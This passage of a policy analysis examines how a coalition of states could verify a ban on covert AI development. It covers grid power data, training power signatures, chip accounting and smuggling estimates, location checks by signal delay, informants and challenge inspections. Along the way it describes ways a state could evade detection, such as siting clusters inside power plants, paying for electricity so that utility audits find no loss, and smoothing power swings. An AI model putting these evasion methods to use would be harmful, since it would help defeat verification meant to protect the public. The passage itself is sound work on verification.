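*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists power monitoring among the ways its proposed coalition of states would locate AI chips. How much the coalition could find this way depends on which records it can read.

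### The records and who holds them

Anyone who wants a large new electricity supply normally has to ask the grid operator, because the operator may need to build lines and transformers. Single data centers now request between 500 megawatts and 2 gigawatts, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Once a site is running, its substation sends load readings to a control room about once a second, and the utility's meter records how much electricity the customer uses.

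| Record | Holder | What it can show | Access for a foreign state without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection requests | Grid operators and regulators | Large loads before they start | Partly public in some countries, otherwise espionage |
| Substation loads | Grid operators | Changes within seconds | Espionage |
| Customer meters | Local utilities | The use of a single building | Espionage, or a sensor near the supply line |
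| Generation and fuel records | Power companies and ministries | Whether production matches reported use | Often public as national totals, rarely for single plants |

Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to monitor a state's electricity use without its consent: stealing grid data and using devices to measure activity on the grid. Someone would probably have to place a device near the right line, so devices are better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching a whole country.

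Published figures are easier to get, but a government can falsify them. It would have to do so consistently, because the figures must balance:

generation + imports = recorded use + losses + exports + unrecorded use

Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent for this kind of check, in which economists compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. A hidden cluster would cause a much smaller discrepancy than an exaggerated growth rate would.

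### A steady load against a varying background

Utilities can predict most of the daily load from the weather, the season and the day of the week. A new load stands out if it is large compared with the variation they can't explain:

signal ratio = new load ÷ unexplained variation

The table applies this to three loads and sets the minimum ratio for an alarm at 3. The variation and the three smaller grids are invented. The American average comes from *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), which reports that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity.

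| Where the verifier measures | Average load | Unexplained daily variation | 1 MW | 20 MW | 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder (a line serving one district) | 10 MW | 0.3 MW | 3.3 | Too large for the line | Too large for the line |
| Substation | 100 MW | 2 MW | 0.5 | 10 | Needs its own substation |
| Region | 2,000 MW | 40 MW | 0.025 | 0.5 | 5 |
| United States | 457,000 MW | 4,570 MW | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

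A 20-megawatt load supports roughly 12,000 to 18,000 H100e, a range that includes the middle case of 16,600. That load is obvious at the substation but too small to notice in the regional total. A 200-megawatt load is noticeable in the regional total but not in the national one.

Patience helps, because random variation averages out. If a verifier compares n days before the load starts with n days after it, the smallest load that stands out is:

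smallest visible load = 3 × unexplained variation × √(2 ÷ n)

With 100 days on each side, this is 17 megawatts for the region and about 1,900 for the United States. Real figures would be higher, because a warm month or a slow economy shifts electricity use in the same direction on many days.

The verifier would also have to work out what the new load was. American data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018, and from then to 2023 they added the equivalent of eleven 200-megawatt loads a year on average. New factories also add steady loads, and the totals don't show which loads run AI chips.

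Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little for power data to help find secret data centers. Their conclusion is convincing for a foreign state with regional data but too pessimistic for a verifier with substation data. Regional totals add little to what a foreign state can learn from satellites, which may already find new sites of 50 to 100 megawatts. Local readings would be more useful for checking buildings flagged in satellite images.

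### The rhythm of training and the hum of agents

AI training makes a data center's power use rise and fall rhythmically, because the chips all calculate at once, then use less power while they exchange results. Vercellino and colleagues measured this at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The combined power of 16 servers, each with four H100s, varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts while they trained an image model and periodically tested it.

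During inference, by contrast, one server answering a steady stream of requests leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, or 80 percent of its rated power, with occasional sudden drops.

The difference grows with the number of servers. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out, synchronized swings add up in full, while independent ones partly cancel:

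synchronized variation = N × s

independent variation ≈ √N × s

Suppose 1,000 four-chip servers, about the hardware in the low case, draw 2,800 kilowatts in total, and each server's draw varies by 0.5 kilowatts. The total varies by 500 kilowatts if the servers train one model together, but by only 16 kilowatts if they run agents independently.

These fast swings don't show up in hourly data. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training's hourly electricity use to a steady industrial load, while use from customer inference varies with customers' daily and weekly routines. Covert research agents have no such cycle, so their electricity use would probably look like a steady industrial load too.

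A faster meter can detect training. Kimpson and colleagues designed a method for a meter on a data center's main supply. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a peak at around one cycle a second and tracks it as it drifts between frames. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective evasion they tried, it still detected 87 percent of runs within a day. In a small test on real training, that evasion required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

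The method needs at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the usual rate at substations, it found only a third of the runs. Stolen substation data would therefore be a poor substitute for a meter at a known site.

Chaudhary and colleagues make use of the slower substation data by looking for several substations whose loads fluctuate together. Their index is:

synchronization = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

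Here N is the number of substations and ρ is the average correlation between their loads. With three substations, the index is 0.33 if the loads are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centers. The method might reveal a large training run spread over several sites, but independent agents do not make the substations' loads rise and fall together.

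The two simulations also differ on how training affects power use. Kimpson and colleagues model a drop in power about once a second while chips communicate, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues describe surges lasting 10 to 30 seconds during communication. Measurements at large data centers could settle this, but operators rarely publish them. The best results on real hardware come from measurements taken much closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's own power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy.

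Even a good meter might miss a small research effort. Kimpson and colleagues' detector still worked when a training run made up only 20 percent of a site's computing load, but they tested no smaller share. Training uses an average of 16 percent of the hardware in the low case and 9 percent in the middle case. The detector would do better if the effort concentrated its training in a single month.

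Equipment that protects the grid may also remove the power swings that could reveal training. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that smooths these swings with energy storage in each rack. If data centers widely adopt such equipment, a flat load will no longer be evidence that a site isn't training models.

### What illegal mining has shown

Cryptocurrency miners run computers day and night to earn digital money, and some of them steal the electricity. Utilities can find them by comparing the power entering an area with the power its customers' meters record:

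suspicious use = power entering the area − metered use − expected losses

In western Bulgaria, the distribution company ERM Zapad expects technical losses of 2 to 3 percent and treats any serious deviation as possible theft, according to Money.bg's *От битови нарушения към криптоферми*. The company found an illegal mining farm in the village of Herakovo that drew between 1.5 and 2 megawatts, enough for 900 to 1,800 H100e. The farm's recorded earnings covered about two and a half months. Remote meter readings also led the company to an illegal distillery that was stealing only 6 to 8 kilowatts.

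These searches take a lot of work. ERM Zapad made 102,686 checks in the first ten months of 2025 and recorded 999 violations, about one per hundred checks. Most of the violations involved households, and the company doesn't report how many were mines.

Better meters seem to help utilities detect electricity theft. Malaysia detected 379 cases in 2021 and 1,900 in 2025, while utilities were installing smart meters and adding meters to local transformers. Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister credits the technology for the increase. The figures cover electricity theft of every kind, and a rise in theft could explain part of the increase. Inspectors also use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for cryptocurrency mines in suspected buildings.

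Small loads can still go unnoticed for years. A man in Ukraine's Zhytomyr region mined cryptocurrency for almost four years, illegally using about 1.15 million kilowatt-hours, according to UNN's *Over UAH 9 million in damages to electricity supply company*. That averages about 33 kilowatts, enough for 20 to 30 H100e. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100e. A cluster just over that limit would draw even less power than the miner did, so power data alone would not be enough to enforce it.

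In all these cases, the utility wanted to find the load and had full access to its own records. A state running a covert effort controls both the utility and the police. It can also pay for the electricity, so that the bills match the power delivered and the utility has no loss to investigate. The mining cases show that meters can reveal a few kilowatts of stolen power, but they are little evidence of what a foreign verifier could find. They would be a better guide to catching a company that hides a cluster from its own government.

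### Power generated on site

A cluster with its own power supply may never appear in grid data. Gas turbines are the obvious choice because AI companies already use them, but they can be easy to see, as aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed. They also add heat. A turbine that turns 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 57 megawatts of fuel to supply 20 megawatts, so the site gives off nearly three times as much heat as the same cluster on grid power.

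Diesel generators with an efficiency of 40 percent would burn about 120,000 liters of fuel a day to supply 20 megawatts, enough to fill roughly four large tanker trucks. Gas can arrive unseen through a pipeline, but the site would need a connection, and the pipeline's operator normally measures the flow. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs and financial records for unusual purchases of AI hardware, and a verifier could search for turbines in the same way. Few companies make the largest turbines, but smaller generators come from many suppliers and have many ordinary buyers, so orders for them would reveal much less.

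Nuclear power avoids the fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors can supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity and that the United States has at least 100 of them. A reactor supplying 100 megawatts could run about 59,000 to 90,000 H100e, several times the middle case, and might go many years without refueling.

However, only six countries operate nuclear-powered vessels, and rival navies already watch them closely. Most naval reactors mainly drive propellers through steam turbines, so a state would probably need extra generators to get that much electricity from one. The reactor would also produce at least twice as much waste heat as electricity. Seawater could cool a ship or a coastal site, but an inland site would need a large cooling system. Naval reactors are therefore a realistic option for almost no one except a few major states.

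Wasil and colleagues also warn that a state could place a data center inside a power plant. The plant would already receive fuel, and the cluster could draw electricity upstream of the grid's meters. In a 1,000-megawatt coal plant, a 20-megawatt cluster would use 2 percent of the output, less than such a plant usually needs for its own pumps and fans. A 200-megawatt cluster would be much harder to explain, because the plant would burn 25 percent more fuel for each unit of electricity it delivered.

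## Can missing AI chips be counted and traced?

A verifier can also add up the AI chips that factories have made, subtract the ones it can locate, and investigate the difference. With good records, this could reveal that a few hundred thousand H100e were missing. It would probably not detect the loss of the few thousand that a small covert effort needs, and it can't show where missing chips have gone.

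### Why start with chips

Few companies make AI chips, whereas chillers, generators and transformers have many makers and millions of ordinary users. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI chips and does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of that memory.

A verifier can also count chips using the memory makers' records. An Nvidia B300 carries eight stacks of memory, so a million B300s use eight million stacks. If the memory makers had delivered nine million, the verifier would ask what happened to the other million, enough for 125,000 chips.

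Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material. Inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, which always leaves some measurement error, but each AI chip is a separate object that can carry its own serial number. Errors in chip accounting come mostly from missing or false records.

### How chip accounting works

For one country, the calculation is:

missing chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips located

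Inspectors would have to check every stage of a chip's life:

1. **Production.** Factories print chips on silicon wafers, each with room for about 60 chips of the H100's size, and some chips are always defective. If a factory reports 40 working chips per wafer but gets 42, 5 percent of its chips appear in no record. Inspectors therefore need to count chips after testing, not just wafers.
2. **Sales.** A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone switches it on. Each seller's records have to match the next buyer's.
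3. **Customs.** Exports that one country records should match the imports recorded by the other.
4. **Installation.** Inspectors compare serial numbers at a data center with the owner's list. They don't have to check every chip, as the formula below shows.
5. **Failure and scrapping.** Owners report broken chips, and inspectors check that someone has destroyed them.

At a large site, the chance that a random check finds at least one missing chip is approximately:

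chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 1 percent of the chips on the list are missing, inspectors who check 300 have a 95 percent chance of noticing that any are missing. If 0.1 percent are missing, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

Small errors add up to many chips when the stock is large. If the verifier's total is uncertain by 1 percent in the *Plan A* scenario's world of 200 million H100e, the gap is:

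200 million × 0.01 = 2 million H100e

That is more than seven times the high case of 262,000 H100e and almost 500 times the low case of 4,100. The verifier needs a total accurate to 0.13 percent to notice the loss of 262,000 H100e, and to 0.002 percent to notice the loss of 4,100.

False failure reports alone could produce such a gap. If owners reported that 5 percent of their chips failed in a year, but only 4 percent did, the false reports would cover 2 million H100e.

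Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. If each of 1,000 sites holds 200,000 H100e and its count is off by a random 1 percent, the total is off by about 2,000 × √1,000, or 63,000. But deliberate underreporting or a wrong assumption about failure rates pushes every count in the same direction.

Counting chips separately for each country also narrows the gap. A country with a tenth of the 200 million H100e would have 20 million, and a 1 percent uncertainty in its count would be 200,000. However, the count would not include chips smuggled in from elsewhere.

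### What *Plan A* expects

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario, comes with an estimate of how many chips China could divert before an agreement. The group assumes that China starts a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. On those assumptions, it estimates with 80 percent confidence that China would divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e in the scenario. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 percent.

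The estimate of what China could obtain also depends on counting a diversion as caught only if the United States gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might still strongly suspect a diversion of that size. An earlier start would also give China more time to collect chips.

If the world's stock doubles from 100 million to 200 million H100e in the last year before the deal, diverting 1.5 million would take 1.5 percent of that year's new chips. If China lawfully received a tenth of the new chips, it would have to hide 15 percent of its share or get chips from elsewhere. Careful national accounting should detect a loss that large, so the estimate depends heavily on smuggling through other countries.

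The covert project in one branch of the scenario has only about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median estimate of what China could obtain through diversion. That median makes no allowance for chips that inspectors find after the deal begins. If the estimate follows a bell curve around its median, diversion has about a one-in-six chance of yielding 500,000 or less. The branch therefore represents either a fairly poor result for China or a typical one followed by the loss of two thirds of the chips. A verifier should plan for the median of 1.5 million. The AI Futures Project remains quite unsure, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

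### What smugglers have already moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling since then can be used to test the estimate. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and compares it with other estimates.

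| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 H100e (13,000 to 599,000) | | 159,000 H100e (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 H100e (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total to the end of 2025 | | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 H100e (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

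That method counts vendors inside China. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,570 chips each. Multiplying them and dividing by 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips, close to the CNAS median.

A second method starts from known cases:

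total smuggled = amount in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

No one has measured the share detected, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its lower limit is 10 percent, and it gives the upper limit as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another. Every 100,000 H100e in confirmed cases implies a total of 1 million if the share is 10 percent and 125,000 if it is 80 percent.

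| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | Gap between imports and chips located |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| All known cases, 2024 and 2025 | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | Mixed |

Two cases account for almost 90% of the total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

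According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or the discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly authorities act on suspicion. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, inspected a site in June 2025, and then passed the lead to the Justice Department. The two departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed. Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly received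 large shipments for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. A covert effort could have finished a year of research between the first suspicion and the announcement.

American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers, Reuters reported in 2025. By November 2026, the government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes a recent arrest involving more than $300 million of servers.

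### Traces in public records

Some of the best evidence comes from records that Chinese institutions created openly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may have held other chips, and some may already be counted in the case totals.

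Procurement records reveal far smaller numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Their suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

Chinese companies have also revealed plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Quartz. The chips were meant for about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and the companies had no licenses to buy them. The plans show demand but don't show that any chips were delivered, so the figure doesn't belong in a count of smuggled chips. Still, it is about a quarter of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered by the end of 2025, so the plans were not implausibly large.

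Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that there was no evidence of diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. A senior Commerce Department official contradicted him. Huang's figure is about right for a full rack, but many smuggled chips were in eight-chip servers, which weigh little more than a hundred kilograms.

These traces exist partly because selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so buyers had little reason to hide their purchases from Chinese authorities. A state running a covert effort would keep its purchases out of public records and would not need vendors who advertise. The 25 percent detection rate is therefore probably too high for chips that a state diverts itself.

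There is some evidence of state involvement. HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* relays a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security has a special team for getting around American technology controls. The Times report relies on unnamed officials in Asia, the United States and Europe.

### How the smuggling compares with the estimate

Smugglers seem to have exceeded what *Plan A* expects of a state. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even the bottom of its range, 290,000, is slightly more than 1.4 percent of the stock, the top of the *Plan A* interval. Much of the smuggling took place in 2024, but the median for 2025 alone is 2.4 percent of the stock.

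The standard of evidence explains only part of the gap. Prosecutors and journalists discovered many of the chips, but even if every allegation is true, about 380,000 H100e of the median estimate, or 1.9 percent of the stock, are not part of any public case.

Another difference is that smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, often a few hundred at a time. A government that wanted them for one project would have to collect them, and many more people would learn of it.

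Stronger enforcement could justify the lower estimate. In 2024 and 2025, exporters could ship chips to Southeast Asia with little checking afterward, whereas *Plan A* assumes that the United States prepares well. At the 2024–2025 level of enforcement, a competent state could probably obtain more than 1.4 percent.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can prove roughly where it is would make diversion harder. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the computer measures how long the reply takes:

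greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in glass fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers, or within 900 if the verifier cautiously assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers away.

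Routers and indirect cables add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner may fail the location test by accident. Delay can't make a distant chip look closer, but someone could defeat the test by extracting the chip's key and using it elsewhere. The verifier also has to trust the computer that sends the signal.

Location estimates are accurate enough to tell many countries apart, though not always near a border. This suits export controls meant to keep chips out of China. A verifier of an agreement, however, would often have to tell a declared data center from a hidden one in the same country. Moving a chip 10 kilometers changes the signal's round-trip time by only about 0.1 milliseconds, less than the ordinary variation on many networks. To notice such a move, the verifier would need its own device inside the declared building.

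It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped reporting. If 10 million chips report regularly and 5 percent fail each year, about 9,600 stop reporting every week. A few thousand diverted chips could look like ordinary failures unless inspectors asked to see the broken ones.

### The Chip Security Act

The American Chip Security Act would be the first broad test of such methods. In early December 2026, it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill but had not passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

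The Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks by signal delay. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to set its requirements and allows periodic on-site audits as an alternative. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could prepare for audits unless inspectors came at random or with very little notice. The objection is sound, because a scheduled audit shows only where the chips were that day.

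Industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, that tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track chips' locations for government audits.

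The act would still leave large gaps for a verifier. The March version covers chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so it would not help China check chips that stay in the United States. An agreement between the two countries would need a system that covers both and that both trust, and China is unlikely to trust software that reports to an American company.

### Chips made before an agreement

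Location checks and factory inspections do little about chips that already exist. The first declaration under an agreement would have to cover years of past sales, and the records of those sales are incomplete. By Epoch AI's estimates, chips sold by the end of 2025 exceeded chips operating by 4 million H100 equivalents. Most of that gap was probably chips in warehouses or awaiting installation, but a verifier would have to confirm that.

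The problem shrinks in relative terms as the total stock of chips grows. If the stock reached 200 million H100e, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would make up only a tenth of it, but even 1 percent of those older chips would be 200,000 H100e.

Smuggled chips are even harder to trace than the rest of the old stock, because no lawful sale links them to their present owners. If Epoch AI's median is right, China already has 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, about a third of its total and more than twice the high case. If 5 percent failed each year, about 510,000 H100e would still work after five years. An agreement could let states declare smuggled chips without penalty, which would give honest governments a reason to report them but would not stop a government that wanted to hide some.

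### Domestic and secret factories

A state that makes its own chips can avoid appearing in foreign suppliers' records. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If we assume Nvidia produces 15 million H100e that year, which fits the growth of the world's stock, Huawei would produce less than 600,000 H100e. That could still exceed the total smugglers brought into China in 2025.

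Huawei's share of AI chip production could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, though its output might not fall if total production grows enough. Its dependence on foreign memory gives a verifier another way to estimate how many chips it can make.

Inspectors would need to be very accurate to catch diversion from a known factory. Suppose a Chinese chip counts as half an H100e and a wafer yields 30 working chips. The middle case of 16,600 H100e would then take about 1,100 wafers. A factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month makes that many in just over a day, so inspectors would have to account for its yearly output to within 0.3 percent. The high case would take about 17,500 wafers, or 5 percent of the year's output, which would be much easier to notice.

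A secret factory is a less likely source. Even the high case needs only a few weeks of a large factory's output, so a secret factory could be small, but it would still need nearly every kind of machine that a large one uses. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies export controls on these machines as a main obstacle to Chinese production at scale. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced printing machines, and chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

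Toolmakers' sales and service records could therefore show which machines are missing, much as chip records do for chips. Eastland reports that the proposed Match Act would require foreign toolmakers to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. The US government would then learn about more of the machines still running. But if restrictions push China to build and maintain its own machines, foreign records will reveal less about its factories.

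## What do informants, inspections and combined evidence add?

A single informant can reveal a cluster too small for satellites or chip accounting to find. A verifier's chance of hearing from an informant depends mainly on how many people know about the cluster, and that number grows more slowly than the number of chips.

### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that AI developers credited on their models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. The lists probably omit most of the people who build and maintain data centers or work for suppliers.

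The table gives rough staffing for the low, middle and high cases (4,100, 16,600 and 262,000 H100e). The 300 researchers in the high case are based on GPT-4's contributor list, and the 2,000 builders are scaled down from the few thousand at OpenAI's larger site in Abilene. Keeping one technician or guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, and the low case assumes six such posts. The other figures are guesses.

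| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or fitting out the site | 50 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Running and guarding it | 30 | 60 | 250 |
| Obtaining chips, equipment and money | 20 | 40 | 150 |
| Research and direction | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 130 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Chance of an informant within a year, at 0.05% per person | 6% | 18% | 74% |
| Chance of an informant within a year, at 0.5% per person | 48% | 87% | over 99% |

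The last two rows assume that each of n people independently has the same chance p of informing the verifier in a year:

chance of at least one informant = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows p for a project like this. At least four people spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American atomic bombs. Several thousand people worked there, so the rate was very roughly one in 2,000 over the whole wartime project. The higher rate in the table might apply if the verifier paid well and many insiders feared what they were building.

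Both rows are probably too optimistic about a verifier's chances. An electrician might know only that a hall has a lot of cooling. People also don't decide independently whether to talk, because one security service vets and watches them all, and if it does this well, there may be no informants.

AI agents would mainly replace researchers. If they reduced the research staff by two thirds, the low case would still need 110 people and the high case 2,500. But far fewer of the remaining staff would understand the whole project, perhaps ten in the low case, and those people's reports would be the most convincing. Baker and colleagues expect some leaders, builders and overseers to remain even if AI can do all the engineering. They also suggest that an agreement could require AI engineers to be trained to report violations. An operator could remove that training, but the person who did it might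 become an informant.

### Informants, intercepts and paper trails

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. He cites as a model the whistleblower program of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would pay no fines, so an agreement would need its own reward fund. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

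Scher and colleagues point out that insiders may also be motivated by their own fear of superintelligence. People outside the project could inform on it too, and Wasil and colleagues include contractors and local residents among the possible sources.

Intelligence agencies can also recruit people inside a project. Scher and Thiergart think human sources of all kinds could be in use within a year, because they don't depend on new technology. But recruiting them is getting harder. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, warns that monitoring of phones, cameras and online activity is making traditional methods too risky to use. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that human sources will nevertheless become more important as AI fills other channels with disinformation and noise.

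Mulligan also thinks AI may weaken the security of electronic communications, which would help a verifier intercept them. A well-run project would keep its research off outside networks, so a verifier is more likely to intercept peripheral communications, such as a supplier discussing a delivery.

Procurement records can reveal buyers who aren't trying very hard to hide. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It later traced 50 export shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and China. At Colossus 2's cost per H100e, the low case would cost about $130 million and the middle case about $530 million. A government can keep such sums out of public records, but its suppliers must still be paid. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for hiring and chip rentals.

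Skilled researchers who stop publishing or change jobs are another possible clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on it in secret. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people at most are relevant to leading AI research, few enough for an intelligence agency to track many of them. However, these changes would be much weaker evidence under an agreement that banned this research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, so thousands of researchers would stop publishing or change jobs for innocent reasons.

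### Inspecting suspect sites

In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement demands that inspectors visit a place the other party hasn't declared. An informant's report, an unexplained electricity load or a suspicious satellite image could prompt the demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand such an inspection at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

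Nuclear inspectors have used similar powers. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the standard agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give it very limited means to investigate undeclared sites. An Additional Protocol, which many states have also accepted, lets it visit many more places, many of them with 24 hours' notice, and take samples almost anywhere. In Iran, the IAEA used these powers at three suspected sites, at least some of which other states had told it about, and found man-made uranium particles at all three.

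AI inspectors could quickly establish the most important fact, whether a site has undeclared chips, because having them is itself a breach. Serial numbers might also show which shipment the chips came from. But computers leave behind nothing like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can detect. If the chips have been removed, inspectors might find only heavy cabling and cooling equipment, which have many lawful uses.

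Speed therefore matters more than it does for nuclear sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. The low case, on modern chips, would fill only about 23 racks, which workers could remove in that time. An AI agreement would need faster access, with inspectors watching the exits while they wait. The agreement could also treat a host's refusal to cooperate as a violation, an option Baker and colleagues mention.

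A right to inspect makes weak leads much more useful. No government could credibly accuse another on the basis of a 5 percent suspicion, but it could ask inspectors to look. Suppose a verifier has 20 unrelated leads, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, and inspectors recognize a cluster 90 percent of the time:

chance of finding at least one cluster = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.9)^20 = 60%

Twenty inspections a year is realistic. The main American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties allowed 10 to 28 a year, although only at declared sites. Inspectors' findings also carry more weight abroad than secret intelligence, which is one reason *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives for inspecting places that intelligence agencies already know about.

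The unused chemical weapons provision suggests that a legal right to demand inspections isn't enough. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing risks embarrassment and a retaliatory demand. If both sides expected to use up an annual quota of inspections, each request would seem less like an accusation. Scher proposes a different safeguard, in which an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, approves each search.

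### Combining weak evidence

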